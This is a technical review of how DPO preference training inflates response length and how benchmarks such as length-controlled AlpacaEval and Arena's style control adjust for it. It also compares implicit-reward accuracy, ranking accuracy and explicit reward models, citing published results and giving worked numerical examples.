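Liu and colleagues attribute the growth in response length to the DPO loss. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so longer responses usually have lower probabilities. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that the loss acts more strongly on the longer response in a pair. If that response is chosen, the model learns to write at length. If it is rejected, the model learns to avoid it, but short answers don't necessarily become more likely.

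This argument is weaker than it looks because the factor cancels in the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, where the log-probabilities of the two responses have equal and opposite weights. Length still matters, since a longer response's log-probability sums more terms, but the loss does not inherently favor the longer response.

Park and colleagues looked at the implicit reward instead. It had little or no correlation with length on the stored responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. They concluded that the implicit reward extrapolates a preference for length for answers outside the range of the data.

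Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues extended this analysis to the Pythia sweep. For each model size and checkpoint, they fitted a linear regression of the log-ratio of sampled summaries on their length. Length explained the most variance in the 1-billion-parameter model, and for every size it explained more variance when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference model, relies more on simple features such as length.

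Some correlation would appear even if the policy had no preference for length. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, which are positive on average for the policy's own samples, so longer samples tend to have larger totals. Suppose the tokens' log-ratios are independent, with a mean of 0.1 nats and a variance of 0.2, and response lengths have a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. Length then explains 56% of the variance in the totals, so an R² of 30% to 46% is weak evidence of a learned preference. It is harder to explain this way why the relationship in the sweep was strongest at small KL budgets, because the arithmetic effect shrinks as drift shrinks. With a mean of 0.02 nats and a variance of 0.04, length explains only 20% of the variance.

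### A length penalty during training

To counter the growth, Park and colleagues subtracted a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation. The result is the usual loss with one extra term. With $z$ for the reward margin and $|y|$ for the length of a response in tokens, it is

$$-\log\sigma\big(z + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

If the chosen response is the longer one, the extra term already accounts for part of the labeller's preference, so the pair has less influence on the model. For example, ordinary DPO gives every pair with a margin of zero a weight of 0.5. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, the extra term lowers that weight to 0.38 if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer and raises it to 0.62 if the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter.

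The penalty brought response lengths close to those of the SFT model. Win rates against the datasets' chosen responses rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. This is a good result for the penalty because GPT-4, the judge, tends to rate longer responses higher.

Park and colleagues accounted for length by comparing runs whose answers had the same average length, rather than by calculating a length-adjusted win rate. Penalized runs with small betas produced answers about as long as those from unpenalized runs with a beta of 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The penalized runs had also drifted further from the reference model, so the comparison matches length but not KL. It shows that a policy can drift a long way and win more often without giving longer answers. Across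 all runs, length and KL were only weakly correlated.

The penalty also changed when the win rate peaked. On dialogue with a beta of 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the SFT model's answer length within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked then. Over the rest of the two epochs, length and KL kept rising but the win rate did not. In the penalized run, the win rate rose steadily and finished higher, with less than 40% of the ordinary run's KL and about half its answer length. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly makes the gains available from the judge's preference for longer answers, then fails to learn subtler features.

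Length is one of the features that DPO exaggerates, but it doesn't fully explain the decline in win rate at high KL. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tried a length penalty with the 2.8-billion-parameter model in the Pythia sweep. The penalty changed the curve of win rate against KL, but the win rate still fell at high KL, and they suggest that the penalty may even have made overoptimization worse. At low KL, the penalized model did worse than the ordinary one, although it did better for a given length.

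A shorter answer is not necessarily more accurate. In one of Park and colleagues' samples, a user asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The SFT model answers "No." The DPO model writes more than 100 words, including advice to try a gas station and a remark about plastic packaging. The penalized model says in two sentences that renters need a licence and 2.5 years of driving experience, a figure that seems to be made up. Of the three answers, GPT-4 preferred only the penalized model's to the one in the dataset.

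### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

Most developers evaluate already-trained models, so they need a correction that works on the verdicts alone. The standard one is the length-controlled win rate that Dubois and colleagues added to AlpacaEval. It estimates what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's.

The method predicts the judge's verdict on each of the 805 instructions with a logistic regression. For a fixed baseline, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the policy's response to instruction $x$ is

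$$\sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{d_x}{s}\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The model term $\theta$ is the policy's general strength relative to the baseline. In the length term, $d_x$ is the length of the policy's response minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much extra length helps. The tanh function levels off, so going from two standard deviations longer to three barely changes the term. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is high for instructions on which the baseline is easy to beat, and $\psi$ measures how strongly the policy's results follow that pattern.

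Dubois and colleagues first fit one regression to all the models on the leaderboard with $\psi$ fixed at one, and keep only the values of $\gamma_x$. They then fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model separately, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. The target is the probability that the judge gave to the policy's response. They penalize large coefficients to prevent overfitting, and set the penalty by cross-validation.

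To get the adjusted win rate, they set the length term to zero, compute the remaining probability for each instruction, and average over all 805:

$$\text{adjusted win rate} = \frac{1}{805}\sum_x \sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x).$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. A baseline compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns 30% into 70%.

### An example with invented coefficients

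As a made-up example, suppose the fit gives $\theta=-1.0$ for an SFT model and $\theta=-0.6$ for the same model after DPO, with $\phi=0.6$ and $\psi=1$ for both. Suppose also that a typical SFT response is half a standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, and a typical DPO response is half a standard deviation longer. Since $\tanh(0.5)$ is about 0.46, the length term is about −0.28 for the SFT model and 0.28 for the DPO model. For simplicity, assume there are three equally common types of instruction, with $\gamma_x$ equal to 1, 0 and −1.

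| Instruction type | SFT, raw | DPO, raw | SFT, adjusted | DPO, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline easy to beat ($\gamma_x=1$) | 43.1% | 66.3% | 50.0% | 59.9% |
| Average ($\gamma_x=0$) | 21.8% | 42.0% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| Baseline hard to beat ($\gamma_x=-1$) | 9.3% | 21.0% | 11.9% | 16.8% |
| Win rate | 24.7% | 43.1% | 29.6% | 37.4% |

Adjusting for length reduces the gain from DPO from 18.4 points to 7.8. The adjustment lowers the DPO model's score, and it raises the SFT model's because the SFT responses were shorter than the baseline's.

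Length control changes real scores by similar amounts. On the March 2024 leaderboard, it lowered the score of a DPO-trained Mistral model, which generated 16 responses and kept the best, from 34.9% to 30.0%. That model's responses averaged 2,616 characters, compared with 2,049 for the GPT-4 Turbo baseline. Responses from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged only 1,140 characters, and its score rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

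### Validation

Length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, so it could be due to chance.

The effect is clearer when prompts specify how detailed an answer should be. Six models were asked to answer normally, as concisely as possible, or with as much detail as possible. A model's score should not depend much on such an instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across the six models, length control reduced the standard deviation between prompts, relative to the score, from about 25% to 10%. The June 2023 GPT-4 still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8% after the correction, a wider gap than many DPO experiments report between methods.

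"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" also compares the regression with two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one on instructions where the policy's answer was longer than the baseline's and one on those where it was shorter. The length-normalized win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average length difference.

| Measure | Raw | Length-controlled | Length-normalized | Length-balanced |
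|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Variation between verbosity prompts | 26% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Gain from truncation, points | 0 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 40.8 |

The last row shows a deliberate attack that cuts every response to a few characters unless it is much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated responses lose and the intact ones win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and removes them from the score. With GPT-4's responses, the attack had a raw score of 3.7% but a length-controlled score of 25.9%. An extra penalty on $\phi$, which makes the fit attribute poor results to the model before length, reduced the length-controlled score to 12.2%. The correction does not protect against text written to exploit the judge, as the null model showed.

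### When the lengths do not overlap

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if a model's responses are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, or overlap. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval does not check whether it is met.

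Suppose the DPO model in the invented example still has a raw win rate of 43.1%, but all its responses are so much longer than the baseline's that the tanh is always close to one. The verdicts then determine only the sum of $\theta$ and $\phi$, which is −0.32, so any split of that sum fits equally well. If $\phi$ is zero, the adjusted win rate is 43.1%. If $\phi$ is 0.28, it is 37.4%, and if $\phi$ is 0.68, it is 29.6%, the same as for the SFT model. The penalty on $\phi$ favors the smallest correction, so a model that is always verbose may keep most of its advantage from length.

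D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their own experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a stronger model's answers, without DPO. Its length-controlled score rose by 6.99 points, and its responses grew by 1,883 characters on average. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers, the average gain over checkpoints was only 0.49 points in one version and 2.73 in another. A second run in the same table looks at least as suspicious. Its responses grew by 10,001 characters and its length-controlled score rose by 1.87 points, but even its best checkpoint scored 6.5 points below the starting model on one version of MixEval-Hard. Extreme length does not always raise the length-controlled score, though. Another model's responses grew by 12,669 characters, and its score fell by 22 points.

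These cases don't prove that overlap failed, since the benchmarks measure different abilities and nobody checked the lengths of individual responses. An easy check is to count how many of the 805 responses are shorter than the baseline's. If almost none are, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting the model for shorter and longer answers to fill the gap. Using the SFT model as the baseline should also help in DPO experiments where answers grow by only 10% or 20%.

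### When the extra words are useful

A second problem remains even with overlap, because good answers are often longer for good reasons. Suppose DPO teaches a model to include a safety warning that it used to leave out. Answers with the warning are longer and win more often, so the regression attributes part of the improvement to length and removes it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* assumes that length should be removed from the comparison, and the verdicts cannot show whether the judge rewarded the added length or the added content.

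*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 does not prefer answers merely because they are longer. When GPT-4's answer was repeated three times, which adds words but no information, the longer version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers with more information won more often if they were also relevant and consistent.

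People then compared GPT-4's answers under three prompts, first with AlpacaEval's standard baseline and then with baseline answers of similar length. One prompt, called "enhanced", asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Prompt | Human win rate, standard baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Human win rate, length-matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
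| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The length-controlled score estimates the result for answers of equal length, so the closer match is the last column, which gives people's preferences at matched length. Against that column, the errors are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable because it is off by up to 24 points from the first column, but that is a harsh test, since people there saw answers of unequal length. The 9.5-point error still matters because people preferred the enhanced answers even at matched length, while the length-controlled score shows no advantage. The correction probably removed some real quality.

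Training experiments also suggest that the extra text in longer responses carries information about what people prefer. Liu and colleagues modified DPO to give less weight to tokens in the longer response beyond the length of the shorter one. Halving their weight worked best for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.2% with ordinary DPO to 44.0% and cut the average answer from 393 to 308 tokens. Ignoring the extra tokens altogether did worse than halving their weight.

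A developer can still raise the adjusted score by choosing the right length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) took one DPO-trained Llama-3-8B model and changed only the length limit in the prompt, and the length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that six-point difference may reflect real differences in usefulness, but a gain of that size between two DPO checkpoints could equally come from a change in length.

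### Matching lengths instead of adjusting for them

Hu and colleagues propose avoiding the regression by comparing each response with a baseline answer of similar length. They had GPT-4 write five baseline answers to every AlpacaEval instruction, each in a different length range, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and compared each response with the baseline in its range. They used this method to test Tülu 2, a family of open chat models, before and after DPO.

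| Model size | Average words, before and after DPO | Gain, standard baseline | Gain, length-matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60% → 8.33% (+4.73) | 5.84% → 9.04% (+3.20) |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35% → 10.82% (+6.47) | 8.07% → 13.17% (+5.10) |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34% → 15.67% (+8.33) | 10.94% → 17.90% (+6.96) |

Measured in percentage points, 68% to 84% of the gain remains. This overstates the share, because every model scores higher against the matched baselines, and the same improvement produces more points when the win rate is further from zero. In log-odds, the scale the Bradley-Terry model uses for strength, 53%, 56% and 67% of the gain remains. The gains differ by about 1.5 points between the two baselines, which is within the error of a single comparison on 805 prompts, but the gain is smaller against the matched baselines at all three model sizes.

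Matching needs no assumption about how the judge's preference changes with length, and people can use the same pairs to check the judge. But the length ranges are wide, so a 210-word response can be compared with a 390-word one. GPT-4 may also write unnaturally when it has to fill 900 words or stay below 200, which would make those baselines easier to beat. And because the two checkpoints are no longer compared with the same baseline on every prompt, pairing their scores has less benefit.

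A version that needs no new responses compares the existing ones only on prompts where both models wrote about the same amount. If 15% of 805 prompts qualify, the standard error of the win rate rises from 1.8 to about 4.6 percentage points. The qualifying prompts may also be unusual, such as questions with one-line answers.

The simplest remedy is to report the average length beside every win rate, or to plot one against the other as Park and colleagues did. If two checkpoints write the same amount, length is unlikely to explain why one wins more often. If the one that wins more often also writes 40% more, readers know to be cautious. Reporting the median also helps, because a few runaway responses can raise the average a lot. In the Anthropic dialogue data, chosen responses have an average of 80 tokens and a median of 57.

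### Formatting and tone

Length control does not correct for other features of presentation. A DPO model that learns to add headings, bold text or enthusiasm can score higher for these at any length. *Style Outweighs Substance*, which introduced SOS-Bench, found that judge preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a broader correction for Chatbot Arena's human votes. It added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression that produces the ranking: answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large difference and 500 against 520 as a small one. All the models share one coefficient per feature, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model. A shared coefficient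 makes the estimate more stable for a model that is always verbose, but it assumes that voters reward length equally whichever model wrote the answer.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. An answer one standard deviation longer than its otherwise equal rival would win about 56% of votes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers contain more lists. With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to eleventh place and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth. LMSYS warns that the regression cannot separate the effects of length and quality when something, such as step-by-step reasoning, makes an answer both longer and better.

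Later versions control for more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emoji and a five-step scale of tone from very negative to very positive. LMArena cautions that a positive tone may go with better answers. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences between medical answers, also controls for citations. Citations are arguably part of the substance of a medical answer, so choosing which features to control for involves judging what counts as quality.

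The size of the length effect also varies. *RSI Arena* (2026) used the same kind of style control, which has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, and estimated length coefficients of 0.169 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 in two stages of voting. A developer should estimate the effect from its own verdicts rather than borrow a coefficient from another study.

The largest recent test gives little support for treating adjusted rankings as the true ones. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 French-language votes on 116 models, controlling for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, greater length with 8.3%, and more varied vocabulary with 16.8%. The adjustment moved 36 models by at least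 ten places, and the heavily formatted gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. Yet comparisons with external benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better than the raw one. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. Reporting both raw and adjusted win rates also suits DPO experiments. If a gain appears in only one of them, the answers themselves need a closer look.

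## Implicit-reward accuracy and ranking accuracy against win rate

Implicit-reward accuracy, which the training software logs automatically, had little or no correlation with the win rate in the Pythia sweep. It compares the policy with the reference model, but users of the finished model get answers from the policy alone. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) therefore measured ranking accuracy, which depends only on the policy's probabilities. They found that DPO hardly changes ranking accuracy, and that ranking accuracy rises with the win rate only while the policy is close to its starting point.

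### Two accuracies for one pair

The two measures can disagree on the same pair, because implicit-reward accuracy depends on how training has changed the probabilities, while ranking accuracy depends only on the probabilities after training. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 4%, and DPO changes these to 2% and 3%. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. If the chosen response instead goes from 4% to 3% and the rejected one from 1% to 2%, the policy ranks the pair correctly and the implicit reward does not.

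Such disagreements are common. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Meng, Xia and Chen that the two orderings agree on only about half of pairs after DPO. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than implicit-reward accuracy, because people sample from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference model. But they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

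Implicit-reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are easy to confuse. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for generating video advertisements, reports an accuracy of 50.18% for an SFT model and 57.41% after DPO. The first is a ranking accuracy and the second an implicit-reward accuracy, so some of the seven-point gain could come from the change of measure. If the SFT model is also the reference model, it has no useful implicit-reward accuracy, because all its implicit rewards are zero. Comparing the ranking accuracy of both models would have been fairer.

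A short theorem by Chen and colleagues connects ranking accuracy to the loss. Write $c$ for the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response:

$$c = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}.$$

Rearranging the DPO loss for a single pair gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} + c\right]\right).$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the logarithm inside the bracket is zero or more, which makes the whole bracket at least $c$. The loss falls as the bracket grows, so the ranking is correct exactly when

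$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly once the loss falls below $\log 2$, or 0.693, whatever $c$ is. With a beta of 0.1 and $c$ equal to 10, the policy itself ranks the pair wrongly until the loss reaches 0.313. At a loss of 0.5, the pair already counts as correct by implicit reward. The reward margin is then 0.43, so the log-ratio has moved 4.3 nats toward the chosen response. The policy still favours the rejected response by 5.7 nats, which makes it about 290 times as probable as the chosen one. This is down from about 22,000 times at the start of training, but the ranking has not changed.

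The table shows the loss at which the ranking becomes correct. The last column gives the weight of a DPO update at that point. The weight is one half at the start of training.

| $c$ (nats) | Required loss, beta 0.1 | Required loss, beta 0.01 | Update weight at that loss, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (reference already correct) | 1.313 | 0.744 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.644 | 0.27 |
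| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.474 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.313 | 0.000045 |

The policy has to shift its log-ratio by $c$ nats at any beta. A smaller beta only makes the required loss less extreme and keeps the update weight from fading before the policy has shifted that far.

Yuan and colleagues call this fading "premature satisfaction". In their example, beta is 1, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 nats and the policy favours it by 1. The policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one, but the update weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. Starting from a better reference model helps only a little. In their tests, a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through preference training with a method designed to avoid this mismatch still ranked about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback wrongly.

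### How rarely DPO corrects a ranking

Chen and colleagues ran DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data to see how often training corrects a wrong ranking. They used GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds for each, and sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked them correctly. By the time validation loss was lowest, usually at the end of the first epoch, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. If the reference model ranks half of all pairs wrongly, these corrections add less than 5 percentage points to ranking accuracy, even if training spoils no correct rankings.

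The training loss fell steadily, mostly because the margins kept growing on pairs that the policy already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy on the training pairs did not improve much until long after the validation loss had started to rise, and by then the policy may have been memorizing those pairs.

Published models show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for a range of open models on up to 1,000 examples from each of six datasets. The preference-tuned models scored below 60% on most datasets. Two of them had a published version from before DPO, allowing a direct comparison. In the table, the raw figures use the probabilities of whole responses, and the normalized figures use the average probability per token (a geometric mean).

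| Dataset | Zephyr 7B, raw | Zephyr 7B, normalized | Tülu 2 7B, raw | Tülu 2 7B, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue, test set | 46.2% → 46.5% | 49.5% → 50.9% | 46.7% → 46.1% | 51.8% → 51.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | 41.5% → 42.1% | 54.5% → 54.3% | 41.9% → 42.1% | 53.2% → 53.4% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | 23.5% → 23.4% | 43.9% → 42.5% | 23.4% → 23.4% | 44.4% → 45.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 78.9% → 79.6% | 94.3% → 95.1% | 77.8% → 77.7% | 94.3% → 94.4% |

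No figure changes by more than 1.5 points, which is within the standard error for 1,000 pairs. Both models were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, so these datasets are unfamiliar to them. The UltraFeedback scores are even lower, between 1% and 4%, but that test required putting four responses in exactly the right order, which random guessing achieves 4.2% of the time.

Many of the raw accuracies are below 50% because people often choose the longer response, and longer responses usually have lower probabilities. The pair with the largest $c$ that the paper prints comes from a conversation about virtual private networks, in which the user has just decided to check a provider's reviews on Trustpilot. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice, the rejected one is "You're welcome.", and $c$ is 457.6. With a beta of 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the policy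 ranked this pair correctly. There seems to be little reason it should, since a three-token reply will almost always be more probable than one particular paragraph, and a model that ranks the short reply higher could still give excellent advice. Normalizing for length removes most of this effect, but nobody samples from normalized probabilities, so the normalized score is a weaker guide to what the model will write.

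Chen and colleagues also calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect optimization would reach. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen response, the best possible policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If three in four people prefer the chosen response and beta is 0.1, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. That is just enough to reverse a reference model that favours the rejected response by 22,000 to 1. With a beta of 0.5, the factor is only 9, so the ranking would stay wrong even after perfect training.

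They applied the formula to AlpacaFarm, where several people judged each pair, and tried betas from 0.01 to 10. For Zephyr after DPO, the median ideal accuracy was 99% raw and 98% normalized, against actual values of 42% and 54%. Across four tuned models, the gap between actual and median ideal accuracy ranged from 19 to 59 points. These gaps are large partly because the ideal requires the policy to fit every pair exactly, including pairs with unanimous votes, for which the calculation sets $\alpha$ to 0.999. No developer trains long enough to reach that fit, because the validation loss would start to rise well before then.

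### Ranking accuracy and win rate in the same run

A policy that ranks stored pairs badly could still write well, so Chen and colleagues also measured win rates. At checkpoints of the Pythia 2.8B run, they sampled answers to 500 prompts from the training data, and AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge compared them with the reference model's answers. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising modestly while the win rate fell. Training and test loss were both still falling, so the drop in win rate was not ordinary overfitting.

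In a second experiment, they multiplied $c$ in the loss by a factor gamma and trained models with nine values of gamma from 0 to 2. At 0 the loss depends only on the policy's own ranking, at 1 it is ordinary DPO, and at 2 the reference model's term is doubled. With gamma at 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. To explain this, they speculate that widening the margins far from the reference model damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

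The distance on their graphs is how far the model's weights have moved, not KL divergence. The weights can move a long way while the KL stays at zero. For example, doubling the value matrix in an attention layer (with any bias) and halving the output matrix that follows leaves every probability unchanged. Training isn't aimed at such changes, and both distances usually grow within a single run. But a threshold in weight distance can't be converted into nats, so it is unclear whether ranking accuracy and win rate stopped moving together at the same drift as the peaks in the Pythia summarization sweep.

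The win rates are also noisy, with a standard error of 2.2 points for a win rate near 50% on 500 prompts. The decline comes from a small Pythia model trained on one dataset. A similar rise and fall in the summarization sweep, which used a different task and judge, makes the decline more believable.

Yuan and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. They changed DPO so that a reference model that prefers the rejected response counts as neutral, which in the notation above means replacing any positive $c$ with zero. The update then stays strong until the policy itself ranks the pair correctly. Starting from the same Llama-3-8B SFT model and using UltraFeedback with the same settings, ordinary DPO reached a ranking accuracy of 55.9% on the evaluation pairs and the modified version reached 60.4%. The modified model also won 55.9% of direct comparisons with the DPO model on AlpacaEval's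 instructions. (The repetition of 55.9% is a coincidence.)

With 805 prompts, that win rate is more than three standard errors above 50%, so the improvement is probably real. In a separate ablation, the change to $c$ alone raised AlpacaEval win rate by an average of 4.7 points over ordinary DPO. These results show that raising ranking accuracy need not harm a model's writing, but they don't show that higher ranking accuracy caused the better answers. The modification also trains harder on nearly half of the pairs and lets the policy move away from the reference model on them, and either effect could have improved the answers.

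### Implicit-reward accuracy on new data

The logged accuracy has a further weakness if it drops on unfamiliar responses, because the policy's own answers are also new. The natural comparison is an explicit reward model, which uses the same kind of network as the policy but outputs a score instead of text. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on the same preference pairs. They used three datasets and three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, two Gemma and one Mistral. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on pairs from five other datasets.

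On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward each had the higher accuracy about equally often, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. Across five shifted settings, Lin and colleagues report a mean drop of 3% and a maximum of 7% for the implicit reward, apparently relative to the explicit model. Preference accuracies often lie between 60% and 75%, so a 7-point loss can remove a third or more of the advantage over guessing.

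Two of the five settings each changed only one thing. One switched the summarization task from Reddit posts to news articles. The other kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from Llama-3-8B models, which GPT-4 labelled. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both. The second setting is closer to what happens after DPO, when the prompts may be familiar but the policy has written new answers.

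The Pythia sweep shows a similar deficit on summarization. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, replicated OpenAI's early work on TL;DR with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same pairs in the same order. The explicit models' validation accuracy averaged 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9%, respectively. DPO's implicit-reward accuracy was lower at every size, with four random seeds per size. They use "regression" for this gap in final accuracy, not for a fall during training.

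Huang and colleagues' validation set is a hard test because its pairs compare summaries from 241 combinations of sources, while the training pairs come from 47. They suspect three causes for the gap. First, an explicit reward model is trained on a single score at the end of the response, while the DPO loss involves every token. Second, DPO has a beta, which they set to 0.05. Third, a reward model can change its score a lot by adjusting one final layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to do the same. A learning rate chosen for DPO might also have narrowed the gap, since they gave it the same rate as the reward models to keep the comparison simple.

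### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how the two models compute a reward. An explicit reward model converts the whole response into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and computes the score from that. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one usually raises the score of the other. The implicit reward is instead a sum of log-probabilities of the specific tokens in the response, and raising the probability of one token leaves less for the alternatives at that position.

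The simplest case has one-token responses and a network in which only the final layer learns. The final layer holds a vector $u_v$ for each token $v$, and the token's raw score is the product of $u_v$ and the hidden representation $h$ of the prompt. The difference in log-probability between a chosen and a rejected token is

$$\log\pi(y_w|x) - \log\pi(y_l|x) = (u_{y_w} - u_{y_l})\cdot h.$$

The normalizing term is the same for both tokens, so it cancels, and a DPO update changes only the vectors of those two tokens. Suppose the training pairs prefer "True" to "False". Training does not change how "Correct" compares with "Wrong", however long it lasts, because neither token is in the data. Accuracy on such pairs stays at exactly 50%, counting ties as half. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden representations of "Correct" and "True" are similar.

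For longer responses, the analysis compares every token of the training response with every token of the new one. Matching tokens push the new response's reward in the right direction if their contexts are similar. Different tokens that could replace each other can push it in the wrong direction, because raising the probability of one leaves less for the other. A paraphrase of a chosen response contains many such tokens, so training can lower its reward.

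Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and always marked the agreeing ones as chosen. Both the explicit and the implicit reward ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. The researchers then reworded the responses without changing their meaning. The explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward preferred the disagreeing response in almost every pair, and its accuracy fell to about 2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

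This is an extreme case because the training data contained only eight responses. On real preference data with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the effect was smaller and did not always have the same sign.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
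| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards do not always generalize worse than explicit ones. In the third row, after training on chat, the implicit reward was 10 points better than the explicit one on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. The first-row result conflicts with that of Lin and colleagues, who found no difference on held-out pairs from the training dataset. The two papers used different models and training settings, so a developer can't assume either result will hold for a new run. Both found that the implicit reward loses accuracy relative to an explicit model when familiar prompts are paired with unfamiliar responses.

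Razin and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for the gap. It remained when they trained explicit models on the representations of all the tokens in a response instead of only the last, and when they trained implicit models without a reference model. The first result counts against one of the causes Huang and colleagues suspected, at least as a full explanation.

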